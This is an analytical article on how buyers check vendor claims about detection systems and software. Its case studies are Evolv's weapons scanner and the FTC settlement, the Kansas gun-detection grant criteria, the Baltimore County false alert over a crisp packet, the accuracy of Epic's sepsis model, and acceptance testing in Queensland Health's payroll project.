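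NCS4 says that Evolv used tracked changes only to give feedback, that the evaluators approved every change to their comments, and that it changed no individual ratings. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, but its marketing chief's email contradicts this. Evolv also defends having a private version of the report, arguing that an attacker could use details of what the scanner misses to choose what to carry. Prospective customers could read the full report if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

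It is reasonable to keep the list of knives that got through secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the overall rate, which identifies none of them. The agreement kept even that figure from parents and pupils. NCS4 also argues that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports are "not research output", which seems a fair description of what happened in Columbus. But NCS4 was coordinating publicity with a sponsor that called the same exercise validation, and the disclaimer did little to help a school that had seen only the advertising.

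### The federal case against Evolv

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Evolv with a settlement already agreed. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the two counts. In the first, the FTC alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that its false positive rate rose to as much as 50% at higher settings. In the second, the FTC alleged that Evolv advertised the NCS4 test as independent without disclosing that the company had helped to design it, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and had sponsored the luncheons.

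The FTC's examples include a school where a seven-inch knife reportedly passed through the scanners in October 2022 and someone stabbed a student with it. Officials then raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 but told schools it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also suggested adding conveyor belts so staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that these measures made the product more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

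A judge signed the order on 5 December 2024. Under its text, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may still make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results if they aren't misleading and it holds "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. Some coverage described the order more broadly, as a flat ban on talking about performance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked what the company had left to sell, listing the banned topics without the exception.

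The order also let schools cancel their contracts, but only those signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. The exclusions seem to be based on the assumption that a school with that much experience of the product was no longer relying on the advertising. Evolv estimated that the eligible schools brought in about 4% of its annual recurring revenue. Evolv paid no fine and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

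Evolv Technology (2024) replied that the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The settlement leaves the allegations unproven and doesn't stop Evolv from selling the scanner. But the allegation that the scanner doesn't reliably detect guns and knives at average settings is hard to read as a complaint about wording alone.

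### What buyers learned from using it

New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. City & State (2024) reported that the police published the results only after several requests. In 2,749 scans, the machines raised 118 false alarms, and officers recovered 12 knives and no guns.

About 4.3% of scans ended in a false alarm. If each knife set off an alert, 12 of the 130 alerts were correct, a precision of about 9%. Sensitivity is unknown, because the scanners found no guns but perhaps nobody scanned had one. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police statement left out how many riders refused a search, and anyone carrying a gun had good reason to refuse. It also left out how long each screening took and how many officers the machines needed, although Evolv had advertised speed and lower labour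 costs.

Schools produce many more alerts. In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, or one for every 272 alerts. At a minute per check, staff would have spent about 560 hours on the alerts. These figures come from Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, which is broadly favourable to Evolv. The publisher's investment arm held Evolv shares at the time.

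Even so, the article includes evidence in the scanners' favor. Staff in Dorchester County were frustrated by false alarms from laptops and school supplies, yet officials there still defended the scanners, and one email said that "doing nothing was NOT an option". Other districts reported large drops in weapons incidents after installing them. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the drop, and where the scanner itself does the counting, the totals leave out any knives it misses. But a school may well accept hundreds of needless bag checks to find one gun, and some of these buyers understood that tradeoff.

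The security director of the Madera school district in California said Evolv had been open about its scanner's limits, but he tested it anyway. He had law enforcement professionals walk through with "every weapon imaginable" and was satisfied with the result, although he says small knives can get through on the lighter settings. This acceptance test, with the buyer's own weapons at the buyer's own entrance, was one of the better ways to check the scanner, and it didn't require much technical expertise. Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to run such tests.

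### Nine criteria and one eligible company

A school can try a scanner before buying it, but Kansas lawmakers came close to choosing the software for every district that wanted state help. Their 2024 education budget included $5 million in school safety grants. Any software that districts bought with the money had to find guns in video from existing security cameras and meet nine criteria, which the Kansas Secretary of State's *2024 Session Laws of Kansas* (2024) prints in full.

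| Criterion, in short | What it tells a school |
|---|---|
| Works with existing cameras and "can reduce" the threat of gun violence | It will connect; the second part sets no measure |
| Federal anti-terrorism designation | A federal department has reviewed the product |
| Meets two information security standards | How well the company protects data |
| Trained analysts staff an operations centre at all times | Someone checks alerts |
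| Developed in the US without third-party or open-source data | Where the product comes from |
| Has a patent that includes a training database of real gun footage | The company owns an invention |
| In use in at least 30 states, by public and private customers | How widely the company sells |
| Stores no biometric or personal data | A privacy safeguard |
| Detects 3 broad classes of firearm, 300 subclasses and 2,000 permutations | How finely the product sorts guns |

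None of the nine requirements sets a detection rate, a limit on false alarms or a maximum time from sighting to alert. According to *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* (Lieb and Hanna, 2024), only ZeroEyes met them all. Military veterans founded the Pennsylvania firm after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

The patent is the least useful evidence of safety. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new but don't measure how often it works in a school corridor. The reference to real gun footage is more useful, because software trained on realistic images will probably do better on a real camera. But a rival without a patent could have equally good footage.

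The anti-terrorism designation is more meaningful because the US Department of Homeland Security considers evidence that a product works before granting it, under a 2002 law that limits a company's liability. It still isn't a test in schools. Evolv's chief executive told investors that his company also had the same designation when he cited the 2.84 score, although its scanner had missed four in ten large knives.

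Use in 30 states is some evidence of experience, since a company with many customers has had more chances to find its mistakes. A school could learn more by asking those customers how many alerts they received and how many were real. The 30-state rule also shuts out any newer product, however accurate. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security in a Maryland county and chairs a national council of school safety directors, called the rule "probably the most egregious thing that I have ever read" in legislation.

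The 300-subclass criterion, which looks most like a performance standard, describes only the range of guns the software can recognise. A system could recognise all 300 and still miss half the guns that pass the camera. A head teacher needs to know whether an object is a gun, and has little use for knowing which kind. The criterion also does not measure whether the software correctly ignores a phone, an umbrella or a crisp packet.

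### How the criteria got into the bill

ZeroEyes hired four lobbyists in Kansas, and its chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, demonstrated the product to a House committee in February 2024. The hearing was "informational," so rivals had no chance to respond. Carpenter (2024), in *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts*, traces the bill's requirements to that presentation and to the company's marketing. An early version of the bill named ZeroEyes, and the final version kept the criteria without the name.

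The company denies buying this result. "We're not paying legislators to write us into their bills," said Sam Alaimo, a co-founder. He thought lawmakers were making sure they got "a vetted technology". Carroll said similar standards had largely been successful in other states. Kristey Williams, who chaired the committee, argued that children's safety couldn't wait for a normal bidding process and that no other product would do.

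The best argument for these rules is that a legislature can't run a trial of gun-detection software but can easily check for a patent or a federal certificate. Such a check would keep out companies that have a website but no real product. That doesn't explain why the bill included several such requirements, which together left only one supplier.

Omnilert, a rival from Virginia, sells similar software and runs a round-the-clock monitoring centre. It was in hundreds of schools but in fewer than 30 states, and it had applied for a patent and the federal designation but had neither yet. Its vice-president of marketing, Mark Franken, said the company "would love to bid" and that competition would bring prices down. Omnilert wanted the contracts itself, but its argument about price doesn't depend on its motives. A district with only one eligible supplier has little power to bargain, and Carroll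 had told the committee that covering 25 cameras in each of the state's 1,300 school buildings would cost $8.5 million a year.

Governor Laura Kelly signed the budget on 15 May 2024 but vetoed the passage. She wrote that it would turn the grants into "a no-bid contract" and stop schools from spending the money on radios, security staff or building repairs. The $5 million stayed available for school safety. The legislature had already adjourned, so it could not override the veto.

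Missouri's governor, Mike Parson, vetoed a similar $2.5 million programme the following month. He wrote that it "appears to describe a specific vendor's platform", and he also wanted to cut spending, as ABC News' *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems* reports. Michigan and Utah had passed laws in 2023 that required the anti-terrorism designation. Iowa also required it but gave companies until July 2025 to obtain it, while amendments in Colorado and Wisconsin removed the requirement from bills there, according to Insurance Journal's *Kansas Governor Cites Competition Concerns While Vetoing Bill for School Gun-Detection Technology* (2024).

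### The alert in Baltimore County

The Kansas criterion most relevant to everyday safety was the staffed operations centre. ZeroEyes' software sends images of possible guns to such a centre, similar to ShotSpotter's, where former police officers and military veterans review them. If the reviewers judge a threat to be real, they alert school officials and the local authorities. In a leaflet prepared for Iowa legislators, ZeroEyes says that people verify each detection "to ensure no false alerts" and that the process can take as little as three to five seconds. The leaflet gives no error rate for the reviewers, who have very little time to examine a blurred object in someone's hand.

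Omnilert's system in the Baltimore County schools had an extra step in which the company's reviewers passed alerts to the district's own safety staff, who could cancel them. On the evening of Monday 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School finished a bag of Doritos after football practice and put the empty packet in his pocket. The software identified the packet as a gun. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a local councilman. The account of the first step comes from Griffin's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (2025).

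| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's reviewers | Verified the image and passed it on |
| 7:04 | Omnilert | Issued the alert to the district for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department facilitator | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
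| 7:23 | First patrol officer | Arrived to look for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The student said that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the packet.

The district's reviewers, one of whom worked with the county police, caught the mistake within about two minutes. Eleven minutes later the principal acted on the same alert, not realising that the safety staff had cancelled it. Other administrators also receive Omnilert's alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to the district. A district spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that administrators should work directly with the central security office when an incident occurs. The principal went to the school's police officer instead, as many people would if they thought someone outside their school had a gun.

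The report passed through the software, Omnilert's reviewers, the principal, the school's police officer and the precinct before it reached the patrol officers. The people who knew it was false weren't in that chain. The oversight design let them cancel an alert in Omnilert's system, but that didn't stop someone who had already seen it from calling the police.

The company and the district both said that the technology had worked as intended. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that an Omnilert spokesman blamed the false alert on the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student was holding it. If the intention was for software to flag anything that might be a gun and for people to decide, the claim is true up to 7:06. That standard is also very easy for a vendor to meet, because any false alert counts as a success as long as a person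 is supposed to catch it later. The district evidently thought something needed fixing, since it announced about a week later that it would retrain staff.

Under ZeroEyes's arrangement, reviewers might have recognised the packet, and a principal wouldn't have received an alert that nobody had checked. But Omnilert's reviewers had checked this one and still passed it on. ZeroEyes notifies the local authorities as soon as its own staff verify a threat, so the same mistake there could have brought the police sooner, without giving a district official the chance to cancel the alert. Omnilert's monitoring centre would probably also have met the Kansas criterion, which required "highly trained analysts" but set no limit on how often they could be wrong.

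A school district could close the gap seen in Baltimore County without spending much. It could hold back the wider notifications until its safety staff have made their decision, or make those staff the only people who call the police about a camera alert. Either change would delay the response by a minute or two when the gun is real, so the district would have to decide how much delay it will accept. It could then rehearse the whole sequence after hours, with a harmless object and a principal who hasn't been told it is a test.

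### What is in force in 2026

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the Kenwood incident and found that the system hadn't discriminated by race, despite suspicions from the student's family and others, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district had until 9 January 2026 to respond in writing. It told The Baltimore Banner that the findings affirmed its own internal review, and it defended its "multi-tiered approach" to school safety.

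In Iowa, 2026 is the first full year since the grace period for the anti-terrorism designation ended. Kansas lawmakers returned to the subject in 2025 with *HB 2381*, a bill for a $20 million firearm-detection fund under the attorney general. The bill went to a second committee that February without a vote in either chamber.

For Evolv, the main change is the FTC order. The company had to file a sworn compliance report by December 2025, and until 2034 it must keep records that include a copy of each distinct advertisement. If it advertises a knife detection rate in 2026, it needs objective evidence from qualified people. The order has no rule about who pays for the test or chooses the knives, so Evolv could sponsor another test and propose the criteria again. But in a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the firms they inspected no longer chose and paid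 them.

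## Epic's sepsis warning model and the seller's definition of accuracy

Hospitals usually find out what their detection systems missed, while schools and police forces rarely do. A patient whose illness goes unnoticed gets worse in the hospital, and staff record it. Researchers at several American hospitals used those records to check sepsis warning software made by Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals. At the University of Michigan, researchers found the warnings much less accurate than Epic had reported, partly because they and Epic had counted different things.

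Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs have many other possible causes, and no single test confirms the diagnosis.

The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis. It usually recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that it uses 50 variables, including lab results, vital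 signs, past visits and medication orders. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. As with the care home's floor sensors, a lower threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms.

### What Epic's figure measured

Epic's information sheet listed an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUC of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Because AUC doesn't depend on any one alert threshold, it is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show a hospital how many alerts will be false.

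Calculating an AUC requires deciding which patients had sepsis and which of each patient's many scores to count. Epic classified patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis cases, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work.

Billing codes leave out some of the patients who most need a warning, because the hospital may never bill for a case that doctors never recognise. When the model also misses that patient, its low score counts as correct. Codes also affect how common sepsis appears to be. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had an Epic employee among its co-authors, used billing codes to test the model at five Colorado hospitals. By this definition, 18% of 8,206 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.73 and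 its precision was 44%, which was better than the hospitals' existing warning score.

The choice of time window can raise the model's measured accuracy even more, because evaluators often compare each patient's highest score within the window they have chosen. Suppose a man arrives with a fever and the model gives him a 4. At 10 am a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics and blood tests. The model takes these orders as input, and by noon his score is 12. At 1 pm his organs start to fail and he meets the formal definition of sepsis. By evening he is in intensive care with a score of 30. Another patient, who never develops sepsis, has a highest score of 7.

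| Scores counted for the man with sepsis | His highest score | Compared with the other patient's 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 30 | Ranked correctly |
| Until he meets the definition, at 1 pm | 12 | Ranked correctly |
| Until the doctor acts, at 10 am | 4 | Ranked wrongly |

With an alert threshold of 6, the hospital would get its warning after the doctor had already ordered treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this "label leakage", because the model's inputs already reflect the doctor's judgment. In Colorado the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model wasn't running in the emergency departments there, which may explain some of the delay. It is unclear how much of Epic's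 own figure came from late scores.

### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test of Epic's model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019 and defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those that federal health agencies use. They counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, which means that if one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher about 63% of the time. Some reports wrongly said that the model was right about 63% of patients.

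The researchers also looked at what would happen with an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations. It would have flagged 843 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It would have flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so its precision was 12%, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

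Precision was higher in the Colorado study, at 44%, partly because sepsis was more common there. If 18% of Michigan's hospitalisations had involved sepsis and the model had flagged the same shares of those with and without it, precision would have been about 30%. The hospitals and wards also differed, so the definition can't account for the whole gap.

Many of the correct alerts would have given doctors little new information, because only 183 of the 843 patients correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. That is one such patient for every 38 alerts.

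Singh told the University of Michigan that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis; he didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating. He said Epic's billing-code definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The company had built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", he said, although clinicians miss sepsis.

### Scores from before the doctors acted

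Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, then measured how much the time window mattered. They used 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis, and kept the alert threshold at 6. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
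| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A seller could truthfully report an AUC of 0.87 for this model at this hospital, even though the model is no better than chance at giving doctors an early warning.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the Epic model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because any model has less information when it is evaluated at an earlier point. The researchers tested this with a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the drop for Epic's model might therefore have happened without any leakage. The cause of the drop matters to anyone trying to repair the model, but not to a nurse who needs the warning before treatment starts.

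### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 results. In a statement that Jercich quotes, it said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". It said a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses, and that each health system needs to set its own. Epic also said the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model.

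Hospitals do need different thresholds, but this answers only part of the criticism. Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for its own alerts, and Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of the cases, and changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUC. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because a hospital with enough staff might well accept 38 alerts to treat one of them sooner. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, after nurses said there were too many.

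Epic also had results from other hospitals. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care or to care in which staff saw the sepsis warning. Barey said that with the warning, patients with sepsis received antibiotics almost an hour sooner and had shorter stays, and that the hospital ended the trial early so every patient could benefit. She credited the hospital's team of doctors and pharmacists as well as the software. The trial is good evidence that a model with many false alarms can still help when a hospital plans its response carefully. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it turned on the alerts. That evidence is weaker because the hospital compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which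 lowers the death rate even if nobody's care improves.

Michigan may also have been an unusually hard place to predict sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, using the same clinical definition at each. Epic's advertised figures were therefore achievable at some hospitals, even without billing codes, but a hospital could not tell from the information sheet whether it was one of them.

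### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ failure, which Epic said didn't exist when it developed the first model. However, Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, and the Colorado hospitals licensed the first model in 2017. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

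Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters after the four systems had trained and switched on the new model, and it beat the old model at every site. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

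Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch that 60%, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold.

Some of the seller's choices still affect these results. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour as unreliable if no blood count is available yet. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those patients as missed would have lowered Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. Staff may already have known that many of these patients were very ill, but a contract that promised 60% sensitivity would need to specify whether the figure includes them.

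*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of definition affects the model's measured performance. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, trained the new model on its own records and then ran it for more than five months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The researchers evaluated the same scores, from 198,494 encounters, under each of three established definitions of sepsis.

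| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

AUC was highest under SEP-1 and precision was highest under Sepsis-3, so a seller could choose the definition that made either metric look better. Epic tested the new version under Sepsis-3 and found an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, with precision of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity. The Massachusetts results under that definition were 0.89 and 20%. Epic's figures are reliable now that the company and its customers use the same definition and train the model on local data.

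The evidence on early warning is less settled. In Massachusetts, the AUC barely changed when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order, although a measure that gives more weight to precision improved. At the best-balanced threshold, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. That could be valuable, since the researchers cite a 4% rise in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. But the 153 clinicians surveyed in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before patients met those criteria. They were reading about eight past cases, which is easier than spotting sepsis on a busy ward. Even so,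 a warning that comes before the official onset can still be too late to help a good doctor.

Neither the four-system study nor the Massachusetts one was designed to test whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### What hospitals needed in order to check

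The hospitals could run these tests because Epic's software stored each score with its time, and the same records contained test results, orders and patient outcomes. They didn't need Epic's permission to define a sepsis case differently or to use an earlier cutoff for the scores. A hospital could run the same tests before turning on the alerts. The silent trial in Massachusetts was in effect an acceptance test that used the buyer's own patients and definition of a case.

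Testing the model also takes analysts who know how to extract the data, and the published tests come mostly from large teaching hospitals, so small hospitals depend much more on what the seller tells them. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them locally.

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required makers who want federal certification for a health record system to give customers 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. The list includes who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*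 (2024). The rule set no minimum performance. It wouldn't have exposed the problem at Michigan by itself, since Epic had already given its customers an AUC, but a small hospital could have checked which patients and outcome the figure described.

On 26 October 2026 the health department's technology office, ONC, finalised a rule that eliminates the requirement for these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that, when the office proposed the change, it said the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason may be fair, because the cards had existed for less than a year and busy clinicians may seldom have opened them, but purchasing staff could still have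 used them to compare products. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed the final rule as a whole and said it included several of the association's recommendations.

Most of ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, and the rest on 1 January 2027. Epic already gives its customers a detailed description of the new sepsis model and can continue to do so. Hospitals that buy from a less forthcoming company will have to ask for a description in the contract.

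## Queensland Health payroll and acceptance criteria in a government IT contract

Hospitals could check Epic's sepsis model because they held the patients' records. Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in the Australian state of Queensland, could judge its new payroll system even more easily, since employees soon notice when their pay is wrong. It also had an outside tester to run an acceptance test with strict written pass levels. The system didn't meet those levels, so the state and its supplier, IBM, relaxed them.

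The payroll system was ordinary software, but few government IT contracts have such a detailed public record. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* (Chesterman, 2013) reconstructed the project from contracts, minutes and testimony. Chesterman, a retired judge, examined 60 witnesses in 36 days of public hearings, according to the state's premier (Newman, 2013, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report*). Chesterman found many of their answers evasive and some dishonest.

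### How IBM became the prime contractor

Queensland Health paid about 78,000 people every fortnight under 13 awards (binding sets of pay rules for particular groups of workers). The Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010) counted more than 200 allowances and about 24,000 combinations of staff groups and pay rules. The old payroll system, LATTICE, couldn't handle all of this, and near the end of its use staff were correcting the pay of about one employee in five by hand. Its maker was due to stop supporting it in mid-2008.

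The Queensland government wanted one payroll system for all its departments. Its technology agency, CorpTech, had made little progress, so in 2007 CorpTech looked for a systems integrator, a contractor hired to design and manage a whole programme. CorpTech would sign the contract for a system that Queensland Health would have to use.

CorpTech approached ten companies in July, and three made final offers: IBM, Accenture and Logica. IBM won in December with a price of about $98 million for the whole programme (all amounts are in Australian dollars). Chesterman concluded that the state shouldn't have appointed IBM. Nobody had examined its low price carefully enough. Terry Burns, a contractor advising CorpTech, had in effect told the leaders of the scoring panel to change their scores, and Chesterman found evidence that he favoured IBM. IBM employees had also tried to obtain or use rivals' confidential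 information. Chesterman added that nobody can know whether another company would have done better.

By October 2008 IBM had met none of the contract's performance criteria and was forecasting a total cost of $181 million, close to Accenture's original offer. The state abandoned the wider programme a few months later but kept IBM on to finish the hospital payroll.

### A scope written in about a month

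The contract's first description of the hospital payroll repeated much of IBM's own bid. The state then paid IBM $910,355 to define the scope in detail. IBM was to work with a state design body, headed at first by Burns, to identify the hospitals' critical needs and keep them to "an absolute minimum". The new payroll was meant to be a stopgap, so that the hospitals could leave LATTICE quickly.

IBM sent a draft of the detailed scope on 24 December 2007 and had received no comments two weeks later. CorpTech signed the $6.19 million statement of work on 22 January 2008, and the state accepted the detailed scope about a month later. The auditors found no record that Queensland Health had endorsed the scope. IBM had listed several unresolved questions and warned that the answers might change the scope, and that the state could expect to pay for any changes.

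To save time, IBM started from a payroll system already running in the state's housing department. That department had no rosters and only a few groups of staff with their own pay calculations, while Queensland Health had more than 220 such groups and nurses working shifts. An IBM witness told the inquiry that a basic check would have shown the housing system to be seriously deficient, but he didn't know of anyone at IBM who had done one.

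Within months, gaps appeared in the scope documents, which didn't make clear who would connect the payroll to the hospitals' accounting system. The parties were also still disputing staff transfers, month-end accounts and nurses with more than one job in 2009. Janette Jones, who directed Queensland Health's payroll, had written early on that the accuracy of payments should be "similar to, or improved on" the old system's. The hospitals could have turned this into a maximum error rate, but the parties spent the next two years arguing over lists of functions.

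Damon Atzeni, the manager responsible for explaining the hospitals' needs to IBM, wrote at the time that he had little confidence the company understood them. But he didn't correct the working documents IBM had sent him in early January, which he knew it would rely on. Chesterman thought the best way for IBM to learn what the hospitals needed might have been to sit beside payroll clerks and watch them work. An IBM manager said this would have taken "an enormous amount of time".

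The state and IBM then had to negotiate each omission. In mid-2008 the state paid IBM $1.88 million for a delay caused partly by the dispute over the accounting link. In June 2009 it agreed to pay another $9 million, more than the original price, to try to settle the scope permanently. Further changes followed, and by the launch the two sides had agreed to about 220 variations.

### What counted as a defect

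The project's test plans sorted defects into four grades of severity.

| Severity | Meaning | Original rule for leaving the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, showstopper | A whole function fails and there is no way around it | IBM must fix it |
| 2, major | A major function fails, or pay is wrong | IBM must fix it |
| 3, minor | A small part fails, but staff can work around it | Doesn't block the system |
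| 4, cosmetic | A spelling or layout mistake | Doesn't block the system |

IBM was responsible for the overall test strategy, and Queensland Health's project office for user acceptance testing, in which the buyer tries the system on realistic cases. The office's test plan set the pass levels. IBM had to resolve all severity 1 and 2 defects before this testing began, and any new ones before it ended. Wrong pay was a severity 2 defect, so a system known to pay people wrongly couldn't pass.

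The two sides disagreed about what a defect was. IBM used the word only for a failure to meet a requirement the customer had given it. Suppose the scope left out an allowance for on-call nurses, and the software underpaid a nurse by $40. By IBM's definition, the software would be working correctly, and Queensland Health would have to request a change.

IBM drew up a list linking each requirement to the tests that covered it, and pressed Queensland Health to accept the list before testing began. Queensland Health refused because the list didn't include everything it needed. Its tester, Brett Cowan of the consulting firm KJ Ross, ran realistic pay cases with help from people who knew the awards, and recorded a defect when the pay came out wrong. Chesterman found that if Cowan had tested only what was on IBM's list, he would have missed very many errors. By mid-2009 IBM had agreed to fix errors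 that affected pay, but it did not accept that the contract required this.

| Phase of user acceptance testing | Dates | Defects recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | January to April 2009 | 412 |
| 3 | May to August 2009 | 1,003 |
| 4 | September 2009 to January 2010 | 1,007 |
| Total | | 2,422 |

Phase 3 produced 691 severity 2 defects, and Phase 4 produced 805, along with 14 showstoppers. IBM objected that the raw totals meant little, and both sides accepted that between a fifth and a quarter of the reports were duplicates or mistakes. That would still leave more than 1,800 real defects. IBM fixed most of the serious ones during testing, but 26 severity 1 or 2 defects were still open when Cowan wrote his final report in January 2010.

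### How the pass levels changed

The state and IBM relaxed or set aside their own rules at least five times in about a year.

| Date | Rule | What happened | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
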